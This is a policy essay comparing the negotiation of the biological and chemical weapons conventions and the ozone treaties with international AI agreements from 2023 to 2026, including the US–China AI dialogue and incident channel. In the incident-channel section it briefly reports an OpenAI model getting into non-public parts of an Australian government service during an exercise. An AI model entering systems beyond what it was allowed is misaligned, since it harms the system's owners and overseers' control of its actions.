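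While its diplomats were negotiating the ban, the Soviet government decided to build a large new biological weapons programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) places the decision between 1969 and 1971. The programme would use genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses more useful as weapons than natural strains. Its chief scientific advocate, the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, knew that Soviet biology was far behind the West and saw military money as the way to catch up. According to a possibly apocryphal story, he said that nobody would fund ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

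The Soviet Union was therefore in breach of the convention on the day it signed. Its biological weapons programme ran for some twenty years and came to include five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 64 people in Sverdlovsk, probably after a release from a weapons laboratory, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The United States accused the Soviet Union at a review conference in 1986, but as of 2002 no party had used its right to complain to the Security Council. The full scale of the programme became known only through defectors in 1989 and 1992, the year President Yeltsin admitted it existed.

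Nixon's renunciation did not reassure Moscow. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation toured American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and its leader complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the American programme was continuing in secret. Regular inspections might have made this claim harder to believe, although Zilinskas thinks the most senior intelligence officials knew it was false.

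The hurry of 1971 does not explain the whole Soviet programme, because Moscow decided to build it before signing the convention and was rejecting on-site inspection in every negotiation of the period. If the West had insisted on inspectors, the result would probably have been the same programme and no convention. The convention had no inspectors, but Bennett credits it with a norm against using biological weapons that no state is publicly known to have broken since.

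### Adding verification afterwards

In 1991 the parties tried to repair the omission by setting up a group of experts, which identified 21 possible verification measures. In September 1994 they agreed to negotiate a binding protocol. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth, had turned a 343-page draft full of disputed passages into a 218-page compromise. According to NTI, it contained compulsory declarations of relevant facilities, random visits to check them and investigations of suspected cheating. Pearson, Dando and Sims report in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* that more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states had endorsed the chairman's text as the basis for a decision when the United States rejected it on 25 July.

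The United States objected that inspectors could not find biological weapons the way they find chemical ones. USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives the full argument. The ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, so companies make them in a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment, whereas almost any sizeable biological facility could switch to weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list kept changing. Inspectors would see a nearly random sample of such sites, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat, while putting trade secrets and biodefence research at risk.

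This is a strong argument against expecting inspectors to find a hidden programme, but a weaker one against the aim of many of the protocol's supporters, which was to make governments less sure they could keep one hidden. Politics also played a part in the American rejection. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that Colin Powell, the secretary of state, thought the previous administration would probably have reached the same conclusion, while Elisa Harris, who had coordinated that administration's policy on biological weapons, said it would have "embraced" the protocol. Some other delegations also made agreement harder by demanding an end to export controls as part of the deal.

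More than 29 years after the biological convention was signed, the attempt to add verification had failed, and the convention still relies on voluntary declarations. Bennett cites Vaynman and Coe, who found that arms control seldom succeeds when a technology is both widespread and hard to separate from its civilian uses. The one exception is the biological convention, which has no verification system. Bennett expects artificial intelligence to present the same difficulty.

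### How long the chemical convention took

| Counting from | To signature, 13 January 1993 | To entry into force, 29 April 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva agenda, 15 August 1968 | 24 years 4 months | 28 years 8 months |
| Promise in the biological convention to keep negotiating, 10 April 1972 | 20 years 9 months | 25 years |
| Working group, 17 March 1980 | 12 years 9 months | 17 years 1 month |
| American draft, 18 April 1984 | 8 years 8 months | 13 years |
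| Soviet acceptance of compulsory inspections, 6 August 1987 | 5 years 5 months | 9 years 8 months |
| Chairman's complete draft, 22 June 1992 | 6 months | 4 years 10 months |

Most of the starting dates come from a Federation of American Scientists timeline, and the lengths are in completed months. *A prospect of chemical disarmament* (Sims, 1993) gives 21 years for the chemical weapons negotiation, which fits a start around 1972. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (Dorn, 1994) gives almost a quarter of a century. The figure is closer to nine years if counted from the first formal talks on a text, because diplomats had no mandate to draft one until 1984.

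For most of the 1970s the Geneva committee had no negotiating group on chemical weapons. Delegations submitted about 60 working papers, among them a Soviet draft adapted from the biological convention. Western governments demanded on-site inspections, and the Soviet bloc refused them. American and Soviet diplomats met separately from 1976 to 1980. They never produced the joint proposal they had promised, but they agreed on a good part of the eventual convention's design, including declarations, a technical secretariat and a ten-year period for destroying stocks.

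According to *Genesis and Historical Development*, from India's chemical weapons authority, NACWC, the 1980 working group could only define the issues. In March 1984 the United Nations confirmed that Iraq was using mustard gas and nerve agent against Iran. The following month Vice-President George Bush presented an American draft with many of the elements of the final treaty, and that year the conference received its mandate to negotiate a text. It worked from a "rolling text", in which agreed wording was left unmarked, rival versions were put in square brackets, and other concerns were recorded in footnotes and appendices. Agreed passages could therefore stay in place for years while negotiators argued over the rest.

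### Inspectors, factories and stockpiles

The hardest argument was about challenge inspections, in which one party demands a prompt visit to a suspicious site in another party's territory. The American draft allowed them at military sites and at any site that a government owned or controlled. That covered practically every factory in the Soviet Union, but most private American companies would have been exempt. The Soviet government dismissed the draft immediately, and a Soviet text of the time on the Marxists Internet Archive calls it "the same old ploy".

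On 6 August 1987 Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, accepted challenge inspections with no right of refusal. The United States then began to have doubts. Negotiators realized that private plants would also have to be open to inspection, and an American review warned that inspectors might see unrelated military secrets, such as stealth aircraft. Western governments had demanded intrusive inspections for decades without having to work out how they would handle them at their own sites.

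After six practice inspections at highly sensitive sites, Britain proposed "managed access" in 1990, which lets the host cover equipment, log off computers or allow inspectors into only a sample of buildings. The United States, Britain, Australia and Japan put forward a version with further safeguards in July 1991, almost four years after Shevardnadze's speech, and it became the basis of the final rules. Under those rules, an inspection team must reach the edge of the site within 36 hours of arriving in the country, and only a three-quarters vote of the organisation's executive council can stop the inspection.

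The scale of the civilian chemical industry was a problem for the negotiators. It ranged from multinationals to firms with a handful of employees, and many plants could switch quickly from one product to another. Some chemicals also had both civilian and military uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a solvent in printing ink, but a state can also make mustard gas from it. The negotiators sorted dangerous chemicals into three lists with different rules, and after long discussion added a general duty to declare plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals. Industry leaders cooperated because they did not want the public to associate them with poison gas. American officials ran a trial inspection at a private plant in February 1989, and governments and companies met in Canberra that September.

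The stockpiles, some 40,000 tonnes of Soviet agent and 29,000 of American, were easier to inspect, since inspections affected only the states that had them. The dispute was over the last few hundred tonnes. France wanted to keep a "security stock" for retaliation as long as states outside the treaty had chemical weapons, and the United States supported the idea. Even the agreement that Bush, by then president, and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in June 1990 would have let each country keep 500 tonnes until a special conference decided what to do with them.

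The Gulf War of early 1991 changed the American position. Coalition troops had faced an army that had recently gassed Iranians and Kurds. On 13 May Bush renounced chemical retaliation and committed the United States to destroying its whole stock within ten years of the treaty's entry into force. According to Kenyon, this change settled the question of stocks. The end of the Cold War had helped by letting the two main possessors exchange data and visit each other's facilities, but it had not persuaded the United States to give up its reserve.

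Adolf Ritter von Wagner, the German chairman, produced a complete draft in June 1992, with his own compromises where the delegations still disagreed. The conference finished on 3 September, after delegations had argued over seats on the executive council until the last day, and 130 states signed the convention in Paris the following January.

The treaty could not enter into force for at least two years, which gave a preparatory commission time to build the inspectorate. It also needed 65 ratifications, and Hungary became the 65th state to ratify only in October 1996. The United States ratified four days before the treaty took effect, and Russia about six months after. Bennett thinks slow ratification should be expected for a treaty this intrusive. Two years after the treaty took effect, the United States had still not declared its civilian chemical plants, so inspectors could not visit any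 of them.

### Long preparation or low military value

Bennett's interviewees called the existence of the Chemical Weapons Convention nothing short of a miracle. Bennett partly credits the long preparation, which let diplomats finish quickly once politics allowed. The record mostly supports this. Negotiators could not have gone from von Wagner's draft to the finished text in ten weeks without the rolling text, much of which came from the private talks of the 1970s. By comparison, experts began work on the biological protocol only in 1991 and negotiators in 1995, and they were still arguing in 2001, when a new American administration rejected the protocol. Late preparation is probably only part of the reason it failed, since biology is also harder to inspect. But the political opening for the chemical treaty lasted five years from Shevardnadze's speech, and the negotiators used much of that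 time to invent managed access and settle the future of the stocks.

The rival explanation is that governments gave up chemical weapons because they no longer needed them. Bennett also finds that successful treaties tend to cover weapons of limited military use, and gas can hinder the army that releases it as much as it hinders the enemy. Zilinskas quotes a senior Soviet general, Andrian Danilevich, who said that chemical weapons "had lost their significance" after nuclear weapons arrived. Zanders, Eckstein and Hart (1997) likewise doubted that chemical weapons were the most effective weapons on a battlefield, though they could terrorise whole populations.

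Gas still mattered for countries without nuclear weapons or good protective equipment. Iraq used it to considerable effect against Iranian troops, who mostly had no modern masks or suits, and some claimed that up to twenty states were seriously interested in acquiring it. American officials of the late 1970s also expected the Soviet Union to use gas in a major war, partly because Soviet deception had convinced them that Soviet chemical forces were superior. Low military value probably explains why the two largest possessors could eventually accept a total ban, but it doesn't explain the date, because both had been able to rely on nuclear weapons since the 1950s and kept their gas for another forty years.

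## The ozone treaties: a framework in 1985 and binding cuts in 1987

Governments negotiated the ozone treaties in two steps while the chemical weapons talks in Geneva were still under way. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 was a framework convention, a treaty that sets aims, institutions and procedures and leaves binding limits to later treaties called protocols. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 set those limits. Formal talks on the protocol took only nine months, but it came more than five and a half years after the first talks on the convention.

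Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed in the journal *Nature* that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer screens out ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States, Canada, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries banned CFC aerosols in the late 1970s, but emissions from any country thin the layer over every country. In May 1981 the governing council of the United Nations Environment Programme, or UNEP, decided to start work on a treaty.

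| Counting from | To signature, 16 September 1987 | To entry into force, 1 January 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Molina and Rowland's paper, 1974 | About 13 years | About 14½ years |
| UNEP's decision, 26 May 1981 | 6 years 3 months | 7 years 7 months |
| First talks in Stockholm, 20 January 1982 | 5 years 7 months | 6 years 11 months |
| Vienna Convention, 22 March 1985 | 2 years 5 months | 3 years 9 months |
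| Ozone hole paper, May 1985 | 2 years 4 months | 3 years 7 months |
| Protocol talks, December 1986 | 9 months | 2 years 1 month |

### What Vienna settled and what it left out

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1988) obliges the parties to take "appropriate measures" to protect the ozone layer, to cooperate in research and to share data, but it does not limit any chemical. It also sets up a secretariat and a regular conference of the parties, and sets out how they can adopt and amend protocols.

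Some delegations had wanted limits from the start, and by October 1983 Finland, Norway and Sweden had proposed an annex to control CFCs. UNEP's *Final Report of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts* (1985) records the dispute that followed. Canada, the United States and four other countries, known as the Toronto group, offered a choice of measures that mostly amounted to ending CFC use in aerosols. The European Economic Community preferred a cap on CFC production capacity. Its expert admitted that the cap was higher than current production, so European firms could have increased their output.

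Each side had proposed the controls that would restrict it least, as the Americans and Soviets had done in their 1970 offers on multiple-warhead missiles. Each also had a fair objection to the other's plan. A high cap might take effect only after the damage was done, while an aerosol ban would not cover refrigeration, foam and solvents. UNEP's executive director told the group that aerosol use had fallen by 51 per cent since 1976 but other uses had grown by 56 per cent. In January 1985 the experts stopped trying to choose between the plans and sent both to Vienna, in a draft protocol whose other articles they had already written.

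The Vienna conference adopted the convention without the protocol, but it also passed a resolution, which Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's website, reproduces in part. Under it, the working group would continue, governments would hold a workshop to compare control measures, and UNEP's director could call a conference to adopt a protocol "if possible in 1987". The director did not have to wait for the convention to enter into force, which saved at least a year, because that happened only on 22 September 1988, a year after governments had signed the protocol.

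When talks resumed in December 1986, the delegates already had a draft, a target year, a secretariat and a set of procedures. They still had to agree on the hardest part, how much to cut, but had little else to create from scratch.

### What the ozone hole changed

In May 1985, two months after the Vienna conference, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica that nobody had predicted. Researchers had expected slow thinning over many decades, and in the early 1980s they had lowered their estimates of the eventual loss to between 2 and 4 per cent.

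Scientists were still arguing over whether chlorine or natural conditions had caused the ozone hole when governments signed the protocol. The journal article *Protecting the ozone* points out that the agreement took account of neither the hole nor the chemistry behind it. The first results from an American-led expedition came out on 30 September 1987, two weeks after the signing, and strongly suggested that both chemistry and weather were involved. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) calls the hole a "political trigger" rather than a scientific one, because it frightened the public in a way that a declining trend could not.

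The hole helps explain why governments that were deadlocked in January 1985 accepted cuts in 1987, but not the timetable, which they had set before *Nature* published the paper. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* credits the Vienna resolution with making quick action possible, and that seems right. If there had been no convention or draft when the hole appeared, governments would probably have needed another year or two to set up the talks and agree on procedures. If the hole had not appeared, the quarrel between the Toronto group and the Europeans could easily have lasted past 1987. The two events came so close together that it is hard to be more exact.

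Luck also helped. The presidency of the European Community passed from Britain, which had opposed strict controls, to governments that favoured them, and President Reagan sided with the State Department against much of his cabinet.

### How the protocol works

The protocol covered five CFCs and three halons, related chemicals found in fire extinguishers. According to the text in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), each party had to hold its CFC consumption at the 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and 50 per cent from July 1998. A freeze on halons followed in 1992. The second CFC cut would take effect unless two thirds of the parties voting, representing two thirds of the parties' consumption, decided otherwise.

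Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, with each chemical weighted by how much ozone it destroys relative to CFC-11. For a group of chemicals the total is

C = Σ wᵢ(Pᵢ + Mᵢ − Xᵢ),

where P is production, M imports, X exports and w the weight. CFC-115 has a weight of 0.6, so a country that gives up ten tonnes of it gets the same credit as for six tonnes of CFC-11. Each country could start with whichever uses were cheapest to replace.

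The trade rules targeted states that stayed out. Within a year of entry into force, parties had to stop importing the chemicals from non-parties. From 1993 a party could no longer subtract exports to non-parties from its consumption, so those exports would count against its own allowance. Bans on products containing CFCs would follow, and perhaps bans on products made with them. A non-party could escape the import bans only by proving that it was keeping to the limits. The U.S. Department of State's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), a cable to American embassies, explains that Washington wanted to prevent "pollution havens", countries that would expand production while the parties cut theirs.

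Developing countries could delay each step by ten years as long as their use of the chemicals stayed below 0.3 kilograms per person. China's environment chief seemed pleased with this. India had sent only a silent observer to Montreal, and the cable asked the embassy in New Delhi how best to encourage it to ratify.

The two-thirds threshold for entry into force meant that a few countries would not bear the cost of cuts while their competitors carried on. Unlike the Washington naval treaty, the protocol did not require ratification by any named state. Countries seem to have treated its target date of 1 January 1989 as a deadline. The United States deposited its ratification in April 1988, and the European Community and seven of its members deposited theirs together on 16 December, sixteen days before the target date.

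The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure is probably its most useful part for a fast-changing technology. It lets the parties change the size and timing of cuts to chemicals already on the list. They must first seek consensus, but if that fails, they can decide by a two-thirds majority that represents at least half of the parties' consumption of the controlled chemicals. The decision binds every party without ratification, including those that voted against it, normally six months after formal notice. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

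### London and Copenhagen

Governments soon needed the procedure. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent over the northern hemisphere, where most people live, and the 50 per cent cut agreed in 1987 no longer looked like enough.

In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and added carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform to the list of controlled substances. Developing countries pointed out that industrialised countries had consumed more than 80 per cent of the CFCs, and got a fund to help them pay for the change. The fund received pledges of $2.1 billion between 1991 and 2005, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2010). In Copenhagen in November 1992, the parties brought the end of CFC production in industrialised countries forward to 1996 and put limits on some of the substitutes.

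Adjustments took effect faster than amendments. The London Amendment entered into force on 10 August 1992, more than two years after the meeting, and only for states that had ratified it. The Copenhagen adjustments became binding on every party in about ten months, according to dates in a United Nations handbook.

Every state had ratified both ozone treaties by 2009, according to Kummer Peiry (2021) in *Experiences from Environmental Treaty Negotiations*. The 2018 review *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* credits the Montreal Protocol with halting 99 per cent of world production of ozone-depleting chemicals.

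### What DuPont had, and when

DuPont, an American company, was the largest CFC producer, with nearly a quarter of world capacity in the mid-1970s. If it already had replacements, the treaty would be an example of a technological leader using its lead to get rules that suited it.

DuPont had a head start on substitutes for CFCs. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, reports that the company spent about $70 million on them in the second half of the 1970s. In 1980 it published a list of compounds that could replace CFCs in some uses. It then dropped the research, because the substitutes would cost several times as much as CFCs and the new Reagan administration was unlikely to force anyone to buy them. In September 1986 DuPont announced that it would support a protocol to limit worldwide emissions, and said it could introduce alternatives in volume in roughly five years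 if there were incentives. European producers suspected that it had made a secret breakthrough.

Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont's commercial interests did much to shape the treaty. The American aerosol ban had left producers with too many plants, and CFC prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large firms had the skill to make them. But customers would switch only if governments restricted CFCs. DuPont wanted those restrictions to be international, because American firms had lost an estimated fifth of the world market through the aerosol ban while European firms went on selling. In its case study *Du Pont*, Greenpeace accuses the chemical industry of always having planned to control the replacement market.

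The best evidence against a hidden breakthrough comes from *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023), which tracks American patents and scientific articles mentioning 14 possible CFC substitutes. Both counts were low and flat until 1987. Patents then rose by about 400 per cent and articles by about 500 per cent, relative to similar industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. A second statistical method gives increases of about 135 and 180 per cent. If firms had been sitting on finished inventions, they should have rushed to patent them as soon as the treaty was signed. Instead the counts climbed gradually, and the rise in patents became statistically significant only in 1989.

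Patent counts don't measure what DuPont expected, however. A company can support controls because it expects to win the competition for substitutes, even if it hasn't developed them yet. DuPont's later spending is consistent with this. It committed over $30 million to substitutes in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. In 1988 producers did not expect to make HFC-134a, the leading substitute for refrigerators, on a commercial scale before 1993. A year later DuPont promised it by the end of 1990, a few months ahead of its British rival ICI. So DuPont's lead in the most important product was short, and most of the work came after the treaty.

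### How far this explains American support

American officials were asking for a CFC protocol in January 1985, twenty months before DuPont supported one, but they were mostly asking other countries to copy a ban that already applied to American firms. By early 1987, though, the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted to phase out 95 per cent of CFCs. DuPont had asked only for limits on growth and still maintained that the science did not justify immediate cuts.

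The papers in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) show that the American government argued mainly about science, cost and skin cancer. Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, led a group of officials who wanted to reopen the scientific case and opposed any cut beyond 20 per cent. In May 1987 the president's Council of Economic Advisers, initially sceptical, estimated that a freeze and a 20 per cent cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths, with benefits roughly 100 times the costs. It thought a further 30 per cent cut was also worth the cost. On 18 June Reagan wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." Six days later he approved every option that the State Department and the EPA supported. By then the American delegation had spent more than half of the nine-month negotiation without a settled position.

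Officials also had a commercial reason to want a treaty, whether or not DuPont was ahead. If the talks failed, the courts would probably force the EPA to restrict CFCs in the United States alone, which would benefit foreign competitors. The White House did not think substitutes were ready. A 1987 paper in the National Security Archive collection lists important defence uses that had no substitute, and the delegation's draft instructions describe the freeze as a way "to spur industry to develop substitutes".

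DuPont's change of mind probably mattered most because it weakened the opposition. A president who disliked regulation would have found a 50 per cent cut much harder to approve if the largest producer had campaigned against it. But DuPont was responding to government pressure as much as leading the change. In early March 1988 its chairman refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. Three weeks later, after the panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would end production. It gave no timetable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*.

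Later events did not all favor DuPont. Electronics firms learned to clean circuit boards with water or to skip the cleaning, which removed the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and restricted several of the new chemicals.

### Why a security treaty would be harder

Fewer than six companies dominated CFC production, so governments could influence most of the market by dealing with only a few firms. Customers had little reason to oppose cuts, since the chemicals made up a small part of the price of a refrigerator. Some cuts cost almost nothing because pump sprays or recycling schemes were enough to achieve them. Maxwell and Briscoe doubted that conditions would be as favourable for treaties on climate change.

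DuPont's lead was also unusual because it was in CFC replacements, which would sell better once governments restricted CFCs. A state that leads in missiles or AI would have to accept limits on the very technology it leads in, and it would want something in return.

A government had very little to gain from cheating in secret. It could earn some money by making CFCs, a cheap bulk chemical, in a hidden plant, but it could not use them to threaten anyone. The parties therefore agreed to report their own figures each year, without international inspectors, and left the procedure for dealing with violations until their first meeting after the protocol took effect. The governments that argued over atomic energy in 1946 could not have put off deciding how to deal with violations, because one hidden plant might have given its owner a bomb.

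## International agreements on AI since 2023

None of the international agreements on AI so far limits what anyone may develop. Governments concluded most of them within months, but the one treaty among them took longer and exempts defence. The United States and China, whose agreement would matter most, have issued statements and promised further talks but have not started negotiating a text. Governments have had about three years to agree on a framework and binding limits for AI. The ozone treaties began with a framework and added binding limits two and a half years later.

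### Bletchley and Seoul

In June 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. On 1 November, less than five months later, 28 countries and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration. Its main achievement was that both the United States and China signed it. The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to study the risks together and develop their own policies, but set no limits or deadlines.

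China did not sign the next two agreements. On 21 May 2024, ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration, which repeated the call for cooperation. The next day, a larger group of ministers agreed to work on defining the point at which a model's risks would become severe.

The closest thing to a limit on development at the Seoul summit was a promise by sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. They agreed to set thresholds for severe risk and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. But each company chooses its own thresholds, and no government can enforce the promise.

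### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, started looking into an AI treaty in 2019. A committee first met in April 2022 to work on one and finished its draft in March 2024. Ministers adopted the convention on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature on 5 September, two years and five months after the committee's first meeting. The Biological Weapons Convention took slightly longer, counting from the British draft.

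The convention requires its parties to make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to give people a way to challenge decisions that seriously affect them. It applies fully to public authorities. For private companies, each party can either apply the same obligations or take other measures, a compromise with governments that wanted companies left out. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also mostly exempts research on systems not yet in use, so a company could train a model of any size without breaching the convention.

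The United States, Britain and the European Union were among the ten that signed on the first day. China took no part in the negotiations. The convention needs only five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from members of the Council of Europe, but a year after it opened for signature no signatory had ratified it. The United States signed under President Biden, and his successor's hostility to international rules on AI makes American ratification unlikely.

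### Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments would hold talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva six months later, on 14 May 2024. According to the Chinese account published by Geopolitechs, a foreign ministry official led the Chinese side, and officials from the State Department and the National Security Council led the American side. The account calls the discussion professional and constructive, but *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says the meeting stalled. It recommends that future delegations include both senior officials and technical experts.

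On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this in their accounts of the meeting. The newsletter aisafetychina credits the Geneva talks for the statement. The talks may have helped, but the statement was also easy to make, since neither government was known to want a computer to decide on a nuclear launch. It included no means of verification. The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks until 2026.

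### The dialogue and the incident channel

When President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue on AI between their governments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the coming talks on "AI protocols" one of the visit's three most important achievements.

In early September, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported that the two countries were planning their first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. Despite its title, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua, is almost entirely about trade and mentions AI only in its last sentence.

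Xi arrived in Washington a few days later. On 24 September Trump said he expected no moves towards guardrails. He wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards at the summit that day.

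At the summit, the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Each government published its own version of the agreements. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted by Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes both steps in nearly the same words but calls the technology AI, although the White House had said that both leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

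The dialogue commits the two governments to talking. The channel could be more useful than the dialogue, but they have not said publicly what it is for. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. By mid-November, neither government had said who would staff the channel or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

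These details matter because a government that receives a warning has to decide what to believe. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise. If an American model did the same to a Chinese ministry, China might take it for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, warns of this kind of misreading and says the United States and China still lack shared criteria for notifying each other.

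The agreement was also as far as some American officials wanted to go. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

### Did the November exchange take place?

Both governments had said the next round of the dialogue would take place in or by November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment in command. China's public summary of the September agreement had listed neither subject.

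It is unclear whether a separate round of the AI dialogue took place. By 17 November the governments had not announced a date for one. Trump and Xi met two days later for about an hour, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, and also had trade, Taiwan and Iran to discuss. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account in English, mentions no session of the dialogue. Officials may have counted the leaders' conversation as the November exchange, which would have left little time to compare test methods.

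### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

The American and Chinese accounts of the meeting differ considerably.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of AI in general | Bessent expected an exchange of practices | Xi called for AI to stay under human control |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump said both leaders favoured them | Not mentioned |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent said both leaders agreed | Not mentioned |
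| Slowing or capping development | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from an interview Trump gave to NBC. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), he said that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least that much, but had not discussed what the minimum would be.

The military agreement is more specific, but the evidence for it is Bessent's account. He told CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview, he said that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. The first rule would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover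 only the order to begin a campaign. "Involved" is vague, since it could describe an officer who approves a list of targets without reading it.

Xi's statement that AI should always remain under human control is compatible with either rule, but it does not mention weapons. Neither does the longer official account in Chinese, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), which reports that Trump suggested more cooperation on farm products, energy and superintelligence. The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for what China calls "strategic stability", which could conceivably include military AI.

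*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the military rule would work. If Bessent's account is right, the Shenzhen agreement covers far more weapons than the 2024 Lima statement, but China could still deny having made it. Both governments had published the Lima statement.

### Chips, and Trump's speech

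On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips. The new restrictions also apply to data centres outside China where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent said afterwards that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American developers to keep their lead.

On the day he met Xi, Trump also told the Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. But he acknowledged that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi had called in July for shared rules and technical standards.

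China, the trailing state, is asking for cooperation while the leader resists rules, the reverse of the missile diplomacy of 1967. This seems to count only weakly against the view that a trailing state will refuse to discuss controls until it has caught up. Xi has asked for nothing in these meetings that would obviously slow Chinese developers, so his requests are poor evidence of what limits China would accept.

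Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, much as Nixon wanted to keep his multiple-warhead missiles. There is no public sign that the United States has offered to relax its chip controls in return for Chinese limits on AI. MacCarthy and Schonander think the talks should leave out export controls and access to American models, and cover only shared technical risks such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems. That would probably make the talks easier, but it would remove the main things the United States could trade.

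Some of those things may be worth less to China than they look. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while trying to build their own chip industry. He thought this industry was probably many years behind. If so, China should still want better chips than the H200, but offering more H200s would gain little in return.

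### Fast steps and small commitments

| Step | Counted from | Time taken | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | British announcement, June 2023 | Under 5 months | Joint study and more meetings |
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Biden and Xi's agreement to talk, November 2023 | 6 months | None |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Bletchley Declaration | Under 7 months | More cooperation |
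| Council of Europe convention, opened September 2024 | Committee's first meeting, April 2022 | 2 years 5 months | Legal duties to protect rights, once in force |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | Geneva talks | 6 months | Political promise on nuclear weapons |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Beijing summit, May 2026 | Just over 4 months | To talk, and to set up a channel |
| Shenzhen meeting, November 2026 | Washington summit, September 2026 | Under 2 months | No published joint text |

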